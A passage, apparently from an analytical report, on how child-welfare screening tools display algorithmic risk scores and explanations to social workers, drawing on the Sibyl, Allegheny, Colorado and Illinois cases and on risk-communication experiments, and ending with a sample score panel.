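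A fact's contribution to the score also doesn't show that the fact causes harm. Past referrals add 1.2 in the example because children with many referrals entered care more often in the training data. Deleting the referrals from the database would lower the score without making the child safer. A fact can also lower a score because of how an agency keeps its records rather than how the family lives.

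### The Sibyl project

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough test of these explanations with social workers. The four researchers worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado. Three of the researchers were at MIT, and the fourth, Rhema Vaithianathan, had developed the county's model. The social workers and supervisors screened referrals in teams, spending five to ten minutes on each referral and only the last minute or two discussing the decision itself.

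In an early session, three teams each reviewed seven to nine real past referrals, which were shown with a risk score but no explanation. When the score didn't match a team's intuition, the team often ignored it. Sometimes a surprising score led them to reread the family's history. One team said they didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays and tested four of them with 13 screeners and, in a separate group, 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience. Participants watched a short video, read up to seven descriptions of referrals with scores and explanations, decided whether to investigate, and said which displays had helped. The screeners completed 73 case reviews and the scientists 75.

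| Display | What it showed | Helpful to screeners (share of reviews) | Helpful to scientists (share of reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | A bar for each factor's contribution | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | The new score after changing up to four facts | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Factor distributions | Facts about past children with a given score, and the share removed from home | 20.5% | 8.0% |
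| Factor importance | Which factors matter most in general | 0% | 0% |
| Similar cases | Timelines of past cases with similar records | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers dropped the similar-cases display before this test because screeners objected to it. The screeners had learned not to base a decision on a case that merely seemed similar, since this can lead to bias or a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also worried that people would treat the sandbox as advice on what to change in a family. They thought the general displays contained too much to use during a decision but might suit training.

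Screeners clearly favoured contributions, but the figure of 91.8 per cent is a share of case reviews, although Zewe's account for MIT gives it as more than 90 per cent of screeners. Contributions were also on the default screen, and people who are short of time may not look much further. The case descriptions were real but the data about each family were synthetic, so the two were sometimes inconsistent, and one screener gave this as a reason for trusting the model less.

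Zytek and colleagues did not assess whether the screeners' decisions were right, which the same mismatch made impossible. They asked about trust, and the most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model, in ten answers, was that the score matched their own intuition. In an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, other frontline officials also trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. People who trust a tool for this reason will trust it least when its output differs from their own judgement, which is when they could learn from it.

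Five other answers mentioned the number of factors, for example "very few risk factors". This number is a poor guide to risk because one long bar can outweigh six short ones. A display could discourage such counting by also showing the total of the bars on each side.

### Making the factors readable

The factors Sibyl listed confused screeners more than the method of explanation did. The developers had fitted the model to 461 factors, using a technique called LASSO that gives many of them a weight of zero. According to Zewe, more than 100 factors remained in use. The first version of Sibyl also listed factors that had no effect, and one screener asked to see only those that mattered. The final version shows the ten factors with the largest contributions, with a button to show the rest.

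Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, draw on Sibyl and on projects in four other fields to suggest how developers should describe factors to people who are not data scientists. Among 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, they found only one that had directly tested with users how interpretable the features were. The table gives some of their changes to the descriptions and one from *Sibyl*.

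| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Child has siblings: FALSE | The child has no siblings |
| Gender is male: TRUE | Gender: male |
| M_miss_DOB | Mother is missing date of birth |
| Age in years, plus a separate yes-or-no entry for each age group | One entry for age, with the contributions added together |

The last change also removes an apparent contradiction. The model might have a large weight for "less than one year old" and none for age in years, which makes age seem both relevant and irrelevant. A sandbox makes this worse, because a user could change a child's age group and leave the age in years unchanged.

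Zytek and colleagues also suggest combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into a single count, so that screeners have less to read. This is more questionable, because a screener deciding about an allegation of sexual abuse would want to know whether earlier referrals alleged the same thing, and a single count doesn't show that.

Rewording an explanation doesn't help if the factor it cites makes no sense as a reason. One participant saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a child's risk score considerably, "which I can't imagine is protective". The participant was right that missing data doesn't make a child safer. Perhaps the score fell because agencies tend to have incomplete records for families they have had little contact with, and children from those families enter care less often.

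Sibyl's vocabulary may have contributed to this confusion. Screeners already listed "risk factors" and "protective factors" for every case, so the designers used those terms instead of "positive" and "negative" contributions. To a social worker, a protective factor is something like a mother who keeps a violent partner away from her children. The familiar term makes the display easier to read, but it also implies that everything in the blue column protects the child. A label such as "lowered the score" would be more accurate, though clumsier.

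### Ten ideas shown to workers in Allegheny

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?*, asked more broadly what else a screening tool could show or do. During the fieldwork in Allegheny described in the previous section, they discussed ten ideas with 12 screeners and supervisors, using sketches for seven of the ideas. Not everyone saw every idea, and the researchers did not ask for ratings of three ideas meant only to start a conversation.

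| Idea | Response | Main objection or request |
|---|---|---|
| List the factors the model used and those it could not use | 6 of 8 found it helpful | Show how much each factor counted, and highlight unusual ones |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 found it at least somewhat helpful | Useless without the details behind each factor |
| Compare the worker's idea of risk with the model's | Not rated; all 5 agreed that the two differ | Removal from home is not the same as harm |
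| Answer workers' questions in conversation | Not rated | Requests to see the data sources and how a family's score had changed over time |
| Let workers remove or add factors and recalculate | 8 of 8 expected it to help | Two feared that they lacked the knowledge or would introduce bias |
| Draw a curve of possible scores | Mixed | Confusing, or irrelevant to people who distrust the tool anyway |
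| Warn that a case is unusual | Warmer than for the curve | A supervisor can see that from the referral |
| Show the outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 found it at least somewhat useful | Families are not comparable, and old biases would persist |
| Show workers how their own past cases turned out | 4 of 6 found it at least somewhat helpful | Managers might use it against them |
| Measure decisions by later referrals and placements | Not rated | A placement can be a good or a bad outcome, and late ones may have nothing to do with the decision |

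The request for details is probably the most useful to a designer. One sketch listed "the mother's fourth referral" as a factor. A screener replied that all four might concern the same incident, or come from neighbours who keep reporting each other. The factor's contribution to the score doesn't show whether either is true or whether there were four separate injuries, but a link from the bar to the reports would let the screener find out in a minute or two. Workers also wanted such a list to help them justify decisions to a supervisor, including decisions to override the score.

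All eight people who saw the idea of removing factors expected it to help. They wanted to leave out dead relatives, or a father's prison sentence from ten years ago. But a screener who removes whatever seems irrelevant will tend to get a score that matches what she already thought, and the tool will no longer provide a second opinion. Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge this danger. The workers proposed safeguards, including showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score and requiring a written reason. Caseworkers in Wisconsin changed answers on an assessment form to get the result they needed, which is a good reason to adopt both safeguards.

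The study's title comes from a supervisor who objected to the idea of showing similar cases: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." But most of the people who saw that idea were more favourable, and one screener thought past outcomes would help her support a recommendation. In Larimer County, by contrast, screeners' objections led the researchers to drop the display.

There is also a statistical reason to avoid showing similar cases. The sketch showed the three most similar past cases. If a child's chance of placement is 18 per cent, as in the earlier example, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of three children at the same risk entered care (0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82). A screener who saw three children safely at home would be reassured by very little evidence. The model also compares families, but it uses thousands of them. The supervisor's objection therefore applies to the score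 as much as to the display, and no explanation will satisfy someone who thinks other families' histories have no bearing on this one.

These reactions came from people at one agency, who saw sketches rather than a working version. Kawakami and colleagues say that only testing a working version could distinguish what workers say they want from how they would use it.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

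Explanations could improve decisions by helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones, or they could make every prediction more convincing. An experiment must include wrong predictions to distinguish between these effects.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations with 320 members of the public. Each person made 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter of them saw no explanation. The rest also read one that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

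Explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). The increase was clearest for neutral explanations. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to reject it.

Relying more on a tool can increase accuracy. If a tool is right 14 times out of 20 and people follow both its right and its wrong predictions 10 percentage points more often, they gain 1.4 correct decisions and lose 0.6. If the tool is accurate enough, even an explanation that only persuades people to follow it will help on average. But an agency could get the same benefit more easily by telling workers to follow the score more often, and it would lose some of the overrides that protect children when the score is wrong.

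The extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than the neutral ones, perhaps because readers found them overdone. People also took much longer to decide after reading them. About 30 per cent of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23 per cent of those who read a persuasive explanation of either strength, though this difference could be due to chance.

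Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 328 students had a minute to judge each job applicant, with no advice, AI advice, or AI advice and a visual explanation. The explanations did not reduce the negative effect of incorrect advice. A 2022 meta-analysis cited by Marusich and colleagues found that explanations based on features or rules often give no benefit over the prediction alone. But Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment at an art festival in which explanations helped visitors pick edible mushrooms. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, found that their final answers were more often correct when the AI's answer came with an explanation.

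The difference may depend on what people can check. According to research summarised in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, explanations help mainly when they let users verify the output, and they can raise confidence without raising accuracy. Someone holding a mushroom can look for the feature the explanation mentions, and someone with a radiology report can probably reread the relevant sentence.

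A hotline screener can check only part of an explanation. If it lists four past referrals, she can open the file to see whether there were four and what they were about, but she can't check whether 1.2 is the right contribution for them or whether the child will enter care within two years. Contributions should therefore help her catch false inputs, such as the zeros in Allegheny's scores, and facts that don't apply to the present situation. They are much less likely to help her judge whether 18 per cent is the right probability.

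Experiments on the public may also overestimate how much social workers would rely on a tool. In the Sibyl study, the scientists without screening experience said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 per cent of reviews, compared with 15.6 per cent for the screeners. One scientist who could not make sense of a case description deferred to the model completely. Explanations might therefore have a smaller effect on screeners, whether helpful or harmful.

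A study could measure this directly. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (2026) asked 581 child and family social workers to predict what happened after 12 anonymised referrals. It measured their accuracy with Brier scores, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a prediction of 70 per cent for something that happens scores 0.09. ChatGPT's score beat the social workers' average for all but one of the referrals, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance. A similar study could give every participant a risk score and a random half the reasons for it. It would need to include some misleading scores, and more than 12 referrals to cover many kinds of mistake.

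In 2021 the MIT group similarly planned to track Sibyl's effect on decisions about real cases before preparing it for use. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, still called for continuous evaluation of such displays in use to quantify their effect.

### Colorado's teams had no reasons for the score

Hospital visits fell in Grimon and Mills's trial even though nobody told the teams why a score was high or low. If that result is right, a tool can be useful without explaining individual scores.

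Grimon and Mills do not name the county where their trial took place, but it may be Larimer. Both projects involved a Colorado county whose teams reviewed referrals on the next working day, and both involved a LASSO model from Vaithianathan that predicted removal within two years. If the county is the same, some of the screeners who told the MIT researchers that they wished they knew how the score was produced went on to make better decisions without that information.

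The trial did not compare scores with and without reasons, so adding reasons might have improved the results further or weakened them. Grimon and Mills suggest that simpler algorithms may sometimes help more than elaborate ones, because people use information badly when they have too much of it. If the score helped by sparing teams a search through the family's past, ten bars about that past would give them more to examine, and a team with a minute or two to decide could easily spend that time arguing about details such as missing dates of birth.

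On the other hand, a team that sees only the score can't tell whether it reflects last month's referrals or those from ten years ago. If the team knew that the score came from old records about a father who has since left, it could reasonably give the score less weight. An agency could try to get both benefits by showing the score first and the reasons only on request, which would suit cases where the score surprises people. A trial would also have to measure whether teams then opened the reasons mainly to find fault with scores they disliked.

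The contract was also an obstacle, because the designers and the county had agreed not to disclose which factors the LASSO procedure selected from a public list of several hundred candidates. Showing 170 workers how much each factor contributed to a score would have revealed most of the selected factors. An agency that wants explanations should settle the disclosure terms before it signs a contract.

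### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a table of contributions into a paragraph, which may suit people who dislike charts. *Explingo* (2024), by researchers at MIT, describes a system that uses language models both to convert SHAP results into prose and to grade that prose for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. With a few examples to guide it, the system produced text that scored well on all four criteria, but grading remained difficult in complex fields.

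A paragraph is "accurate" here if it matches the contributions, whether or not the prediction is right. For the child in the earlier example, an accurate paragraph might read: "Past referrals raised the predicted risk most, followed by the child's age. The absence of court involvement lowered it slightly." A language model might easily add that repeated referrals suggest the mother is failing to protect her child. Nothing in the contributions supports that claim, but it sounds like something an experienced colleague would say, and a busy reader could mistake it for a finding.

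Explanations written as prose seem to help people understand a model. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that more than 90 per cent of a general audience found narrative explanations convincing, and that people who read them correctly answered significantly more questions about a credit-scoring model than people who saw only SHAP values. But as Marusich and colleagues point out, the better understanding did not change how often people agreed with the AI's decision. Convincing explanations are also a worrying goal for a child welfare agency, because an explanation of a wrong score can be just as convincing as an explanation of a right one.

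Marusich and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, one that was not based on a table of contributions. GPT-4o made the prediction itself and was instructed to state its answer before explaining it. The written explanation therefore could not have produced the answer, and the experiment did not test whether it matched the process that did. A chatbot that reads a referral and recommends an investigation may give reasons of this sort. A social worker can check those reasons against the referral, but she can't assume that they are why the chatbot recommended an investigation.

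When a language model only rewrites contributions, the agency can use software to check that each factor in the paragraph is among the largest contributions, that its direction is right and that the numbers match the record. An added sentence about what the facts mean is harder to detect, and is probably the most harmful kind of error in a family's file. Fixed templates avoid this problem because a program that only fills in "[factor] raised the score" cannot add a claim about, for example, the mother's motives. Templates read less smoothly, but a screener reading ten short lines may not mind.

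## Showing the score: numbers, probabilities, labels and colours

The teams in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial saw scores without explanations, so what they learned from the tool depended on how the screen presented a few numbers. The designer of such a screen must decide whether to show a rank or a probability, and whether to show one score per family or one per child. These choices can change which families an investigator visits, even if the model stays the same.

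### Why 15 out of 20 does not mean 75 per cent

The Colorado screen also showed, in its bottom left corner, the predicted chance that the agency would remove a child from home within two years. Grimon and Mills give that chance for three of the scores. The second column of the table shows the chance a reader would infer by treating the score as a mark out of 20.

| Score | Read as a mark out of 20 | Chance of removal on the screen | Of 100 children with this score |
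|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Under 0.5% | Fewer than 1 enters care |
| 15 | 75% | 14% | 14 enter care, 86 do not |
| 20 | 100% | 48% | 48 enter care, 52 do not |

The natural misreading of a score of 15 overstates the risk by a factor of more than five. Even among children with the highest score, slightly more than half stay at home.

The steps between scores are also uneven. Going from 1 to 15 adds less than 14 percentage points, or about one point per step, while going from 15 to 20 adds 34, or nearly seven per step. This is because the scale divides children into equal-sized groups, but most referred children have a low chance of removal and a few have a much higher one. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) point out in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* that two cases scoring 19 may differ more in risk than a case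 scoring 6 and one scoring 10. Several of them worked on Allegheny's model, and they admit that the choice of a 20-point scale there was "not a principled decision".

The Colorado workers knew that the relationship between score and probability was uneven, but they seem to have mentioned only the score in their discussions. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because an agency that can investigate 30 per cent of referrals mainly needs to know which ones come first, and a rank is enough for that.

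But a rank can't show whether a family's risk is high enough to justify a visit, because 5 per cent of children will be in the top 5 per cent however safe the county is. A child's rank also depends on the comparison group. Allegheny's second model ranks each child against referrals from 2010 to 2014 (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). If families' records have grown longer since then, more than 5 per cent of today's children may get the top score of 20.

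Probabilities need explaining too. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the Allegheny score as reflecting the chance of placement if the county investigates. A screener who saw "14 per cent" might easily take it as the chance that something will go wrong if she dismisses the referral, which the model does not estimate.

### Allegheny's successive displays

Allegheny's first display, used from August 2016 to November 2018, showed a thermometer with the highest of the children's placement and re-referral scores. In an example from Vaithianathan and colleagues, the older of two siblings scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The screener would see 15, with no indication that this was a re-referral score rather than a placement score. The second model solved this problem by predicting only placement.

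The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that, in a county survey of screeners, 44 per cent found the thermometer helpful or somewhat helpful, 38 per cent had no opinion and 19 per cent found it of little or no help. Those percentages would fit a sample of just 16 people (seven, six and three). The question asked for screeners' opinion of the thermometer and did not test whether they read it correctly.

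The second display replaced the thermometer with a horizontal bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20. The county has since changed its rules for when a text label replaces the number.

| What the screener sees | Rule in the 2019 documents | Rule by April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, with investigation as the default | Highest score 18 to 20 and a child under 16 | The same |
| Low-risk label, with dismissal as the default | Highest score 10 or lower and every child at least 12 | Highest score 12 or lower and every child at least 7 |
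| Number, with no default | All other referrals | All other referrals |

In 2019, a family with an eight-year-old and a score of 12 would have appeared as a number in the middle of the bar. By 2024, the same family would have had a low-risk label and a preselected dismissal, even if the model had not changed. A 17-year-old only child with a score of 19 gets a number near the red end and no default, while a 15-year-old with the same score gets the high-risk label.

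The label also hides the difference between scores of 18 and 20, which is large if Allegheny's probabilities rise as steeply as Colorado's. A label does discourage arguments about whether 18 is much worse than 17, but it does so by making the gap between them look very large.

The coloured bar probably encourages the misreading in the first table. A score of 15 sits about three quarters of the way towards red, where a 75 per cent chance would sit on a bar showing probability. The county also wanted the new design to signal to staff that they were using "a new and improved model". New graphics might well increase trust even if the model had not become more accurate.

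### Labels that come with a default

The highest category on the first display was "mandatory screen-in", but screeners and supervisors investigated only 61 per cent of these referrals. Staff who see colleagues dismiss "mandatory" cases this often will soon stop taking the word literally, so the later name, "high-risk protocol", was an improvement.

The county wrote in 2019 that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model". It attributed this partly to older children, who scored high because of their long histories even when the current allegations did not seem to staff like abuse or neglect. The low-risk default was only a few months old then, so the county's remark mostly concerns high-risk referrals. This is another reason to be cautious about the claim by Rittenhouse and colleagues that the high-risk label did much to narrow racial gaps.

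It would be hard to tell which part of the label influenced screeners, because the wording, the preselected answer and the written justification for an override all apply to the same referrals. A label without a default, or a default without the words "high risk", might influence screeners just as much. An agency could test this by varying the three parts separately on closed cases.

### One number for the whole family

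*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights organisation, uses an invented family to illustrate the effect of judging a household by its highest score, as Allegheny does. The children are 5, 10 and 15 years old, with scores of 5, 10 and 18 respectively, and someone has called about the five-year-old. The screen could show all three scores, only the five-year-old's, or only the highest. Under the county's rules it shows the high-risk label, so the call is investigated by default because of the 15-year-old's score, even though the five-year-old's score is low.

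Taking the highest score among siblings raises scores in larger families. By design, about 15 per cent of child records score 18 or more. A family with three children would have a 39 per cent chance of reaching that level if siblings' scores were unrelated (1 − 0.85³), and a 15 per cent chance if they were always identical. Grimon and Mills report that siblings' scores are usually highly correlated, so the actual chance is between these figures, probably nearer 15 per cent. In Allegheny's 2019 documents, 24 per cent of referrals qualified for the high-risk label.

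The ACLU's auditors obtained the county's referral data from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of a model the county was using in 2021. When they scored children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. When they applied the household rules, 33 per cent of Black households and 20 per cent of other households received the high-risk label. Black households also had higher scores than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not account for the gap.

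The audit shows how the rules sort families, but not how many extra visits result, because the auditors applied the labels to old referrals and screeners often override them. The auditors also question the published accuracy figures, because the developers tested whether a child's own score predicted that child's removal, whereas screeners see a household score. When the auditors measured accuracy in ways closer to actual use, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and larger racial differences. The county had not responded to the auditors' requests for comment when they published.

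But there are good reasons to consider every child. An investigator visits the whole household, and even before the county had the tool, it required staff to assess all the children on a referral. The county's documents describe the choice of which child to record as the alleged victim as "somewhat arbitrary", so showing only that child's score could hide a danger to a sibling.

The maximum score can also make a family look safer than it is. If three siblings each have a 14 per cent chance of removal, the chance that at least one of them enters care is 14 per cent if the agency would remove all or none, and about 36 per cent if the removals were independent. This family would get the same score of 15 as an only child with a 14 per cent chance of removal.

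Colorado compromised by listing every child's score and emphasising the highest. A team could then see, for example, that a score of 18 belonged to a teenager and ask whether it was relevant to the call. Nobody has tested whether this leads to better decisions than showing only the highest score.

### Missing scores and uncertain ones

In April 2017, about 10 per cent of Allegheny's referrals had no score because the county held nothing beyond basic facts, such as age and address, about anyone involved. Between December 2016 and November 2018, screeners investigated 23 per cent of referrals without a score and 31 per cent of those with low scores. Of the families they investigated, the county accepted for services 29 per cent of those without a score and 35 per cent of those with low scores.

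Some screeners may have taken a blank as reassurance. The allegations may also have been milder, which would fit the lower rate of acceptance for services. Either way, "no score" means the model has no information on which to base a score, and a display should show this in words.

Partial gaps are harder to notice. The county calculates a score if it has more than basic facts about at least one person, so a referral can get an ordinary-looking number when the databases contain nothing about the father. The score can also leave out records held under a second identity for the same person. These gaps matter more because many screeners rarely search the records again after seeing a high score. In the county's survey, more than 60 per cent of respondents said they rarely or never did so. Most explained that the score already used those data or that they had searched earlier.

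A 14 per cent chance of entering care expresses uncertainty about what will happen to a child, but the figure itself is also uncertain and might really be 10 or 20 per cent. If 140 of 1,000 children previously given the same score entered care, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 12 to 16 per cent. With only 100 such children, 14 of whom entered care, it widens to about 7 to 21 per cent.

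Neither the Colorado researchers nor the county describes a display with such a range. A range calculated this way would also leave out the bigger risk that the agency now removes children more or less readily than when the developers collected their data.

### When the screen said 100 per cent

Illinois tried a tool with a much more alarming display, Rapid Safety Feedback, a version of the Eckerd tool that Eiermann studied in other states. It gave children a score from 1 to 100, which the state's Department of Children and Family Services said publicly rated their risk of death or severe injury in the next two years. According to a Chicago Tribune story quoted in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), the tool gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 per cent or more. For 369 children, all under nine, the figure was 100 per cent.

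The counts are well supported. The Tribune took them from internal department data obtained under public records laws. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) and other reports repeated the newspaper's figures, so they add little evidence. But the supplier, the non-profit Eckerd Connects, repeated both numbers in its reply without disputing them. It objected, correctly, that 4,100 was less than 3 per cent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed in two years.

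The figures cannot have been accurate probabilities. If they had been, the department should have expected at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children to die or suffer severe injury within two years. They do not look like percentile ranks either, since about 15,000 of 150,000 cases would then have scored above 90. Eckerd said the scores represented how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and that it had corrected "confusing" wording on the department's portal. The company also regretted language suggesting it could predict the probability of harm, according to the Associated Press' *Illinois child welfare to end use of predictive program*.

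A case can closely match past fatal cases and still have a low probability of death. Suppose that 90 of 100 children who died had a young mother, an earlier investigation and a parent with a drug problem, and that 10,000 other children in the state had the same history. A new child with this history closely matches the fatal cases, but the chance of death is 90 in 10,090, or about 0.9 per cent.

Numbers like those in Illinois can quickly destroy a worker's trust. A caseworker with 20 children marked at 90 per cent would expect 18 of them to come to serious harm. If the true risk were 2 per cent, there would be a two in three chance that none of them did. She would then have good reason to ignore the next score of 90 per cent, even if that child was in real danger. A prediction of 100 per cent is even easier to discredit because, unlike a prediction of 14 per cent, it can be disproved by one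 child who stays safe.

Nobody measured trust in Illinois, but the Chicago Tribune reported that the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. The tool had not given a high score to Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who was found dead in her home in April 2017. The department had investigated her family at least ten times. Its director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme that year because, she said, it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Chicago Tribune, *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*).

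Her complaint was about accuracy, so better wording might not have saved the tool. Eckerd blamed errors in the department's data and said it had recommended the scores for trained reviewers, not frontline caseworkers. Bad data could explain some wrong scores, but not why a measure of similarity appeared on screen as a probability of death.

Allegheny has a milder version of this problem. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal from home. Harm and removal overlap, but a screener who believes the score measures harm will find it harder to dismiss a high score.

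### Experiments borrowed from other fields

Most research on how to present risk comes from medicine. None of the experiments in this section tested social workers, so they can suggest ways to display a score but do not show that a display would work at a child abuse hotline.

The best-known finding is that counts of people are easier to reason with than percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, asked 48 doctors how likely it was that a patient with a positive test had the disease. The doctors answered correctly about 10 per cent of the time when given percentages and 46 per cent of the time when given counts. A Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues (2011), *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, also found that health professionals and patients understood counts better.

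However, the doctors had to combine several numbers, including how common the disease was and how often the test gave false alarms. A supervisor faces a similar task when working out how many flagged families will have a child placed. A screener who reads one child's chance of removal has only a single figure to understand, and for single figures the advantage of counts is doubtful. Woloshin and Schwartz (2011), in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, tested several formats on almost 3,000 US adults and found that plain percentages did at least as well as counts.

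Stating a risk as a count rather than a percentage can also change what professionals decide. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those who read that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of committing violence, 21 per cent refused, compared with 41 per cent of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would do so. This is probably the most relevant of these experiments, because the clinicians, like screeners, were judging danger to other people under uncertainty. It suggests that "14 in 100" could lead to more investigations than "14 per cent", perhaps because readers picture the 14. Adding that the other 86 stayed at home might counteract this, but it might also make screeners too relaxed.

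Verbal labels are less precise than they seem. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a chance above 90 per cent. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a much lower chance, even when they could consult the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. "High risk" is vaguer than "very likely" because it also omits the outcome being predicted. An agency that wants to use a label should print the probability next to it.

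An icon array is a grid of small figures, for example 100 children with 14 of them shaded. In a review of health research, *Designing Visual Aids That Promote Risk Literacy* (2017), Garcia-Retamero and Cokely concluded that simple, well-designed pictures of this kind often help people understand risks, including those who are weak at maths. But a referral with four children would need four grids, and a screening team may have only a minute or two. If the icons are coloured, red and green are a poor pair because about one man in twelve has trouble telling them apart.

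Designers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear undermining trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that a numerical range reduced the public's trust only slightly, and less than a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. Some of Allegheny's workers found a curve of possible scores confusing, so a numerical range is the safer choice.

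### A sample score panel

The panel below is for an invented referral about a five-year-old with a 15-year-old brother. The chances of 14 and 48 in 100 come from Colorado, but the average and the range are made up. The panel gives the probability more prominence than the rank. On Colorado's figures, it would show 14 in 100 or less for all children with scores of 1 to 15, who make up three quarters of the total. Screeners might conclude that hardly anybody is at risk, so the panel also gives the average.

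The panel is also longer than the display in the Colorado trial, where hospital visits fell although teams discussed only a number from 1 to 20. An agency that already has a simple display should test the panel against it before switching. It could start by asking screeners how many of 100 children with a given score entered care. In Allegheny's early follow-up survey, 94 per cent of screeners said that they understood what the score predicted, but nobody tested their understanding. Allegheny itself is considering a different change, from one score to several scores for different outcomes.

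| Element | Wording on the panel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Event and period | "Chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years" | Untested. Illinois shows the danger of naming the wrong event |
| A line for each child | "Child aged 5 (subject of the call): 14 in 100. Brother aged 15: 48 in 100" | The Colorado trial listed a score for each child, but did not test this feature separately |
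| Both outcomes | "Of 100 children with this score, 14 entered care and 86 did not" | Borrowed from medicine and forensic psychiatry, with mixed results |
| Average | "All referred children: 7 in 100" | Untested |
| Rank, in smaller type | "Score 15 of 20: higher than about 70% of past referrals" | Teams in the Colorado trial used the rank. Making it less prominent is untested |
| Range | "Likely range: 12 to 16 in 100" | Borrowed from experiments on the public |
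| Missing records | "No records found for the father. This does not mean low risk" | Untested. Allegheny's software fault shows why gaps should be visible |
| What the score leaves out | "Does not take account of today's allegation" | Colorado's workers learned this in training. Untested as a line on the screen |
| Time and source | "Calculated today at 9.40. Open the records" | Access to correct records probably limited the harm from wrong scores in Allegheny. The link itself is untested |
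| Decision | "Investigate" and "Do not investigate", with neither selected | Colorado's teams had no default. Allegheny's evidence on defaults is mixed |
| Colour and risk labels | None | Untested on social workers, apart from the survey about the thermometer |
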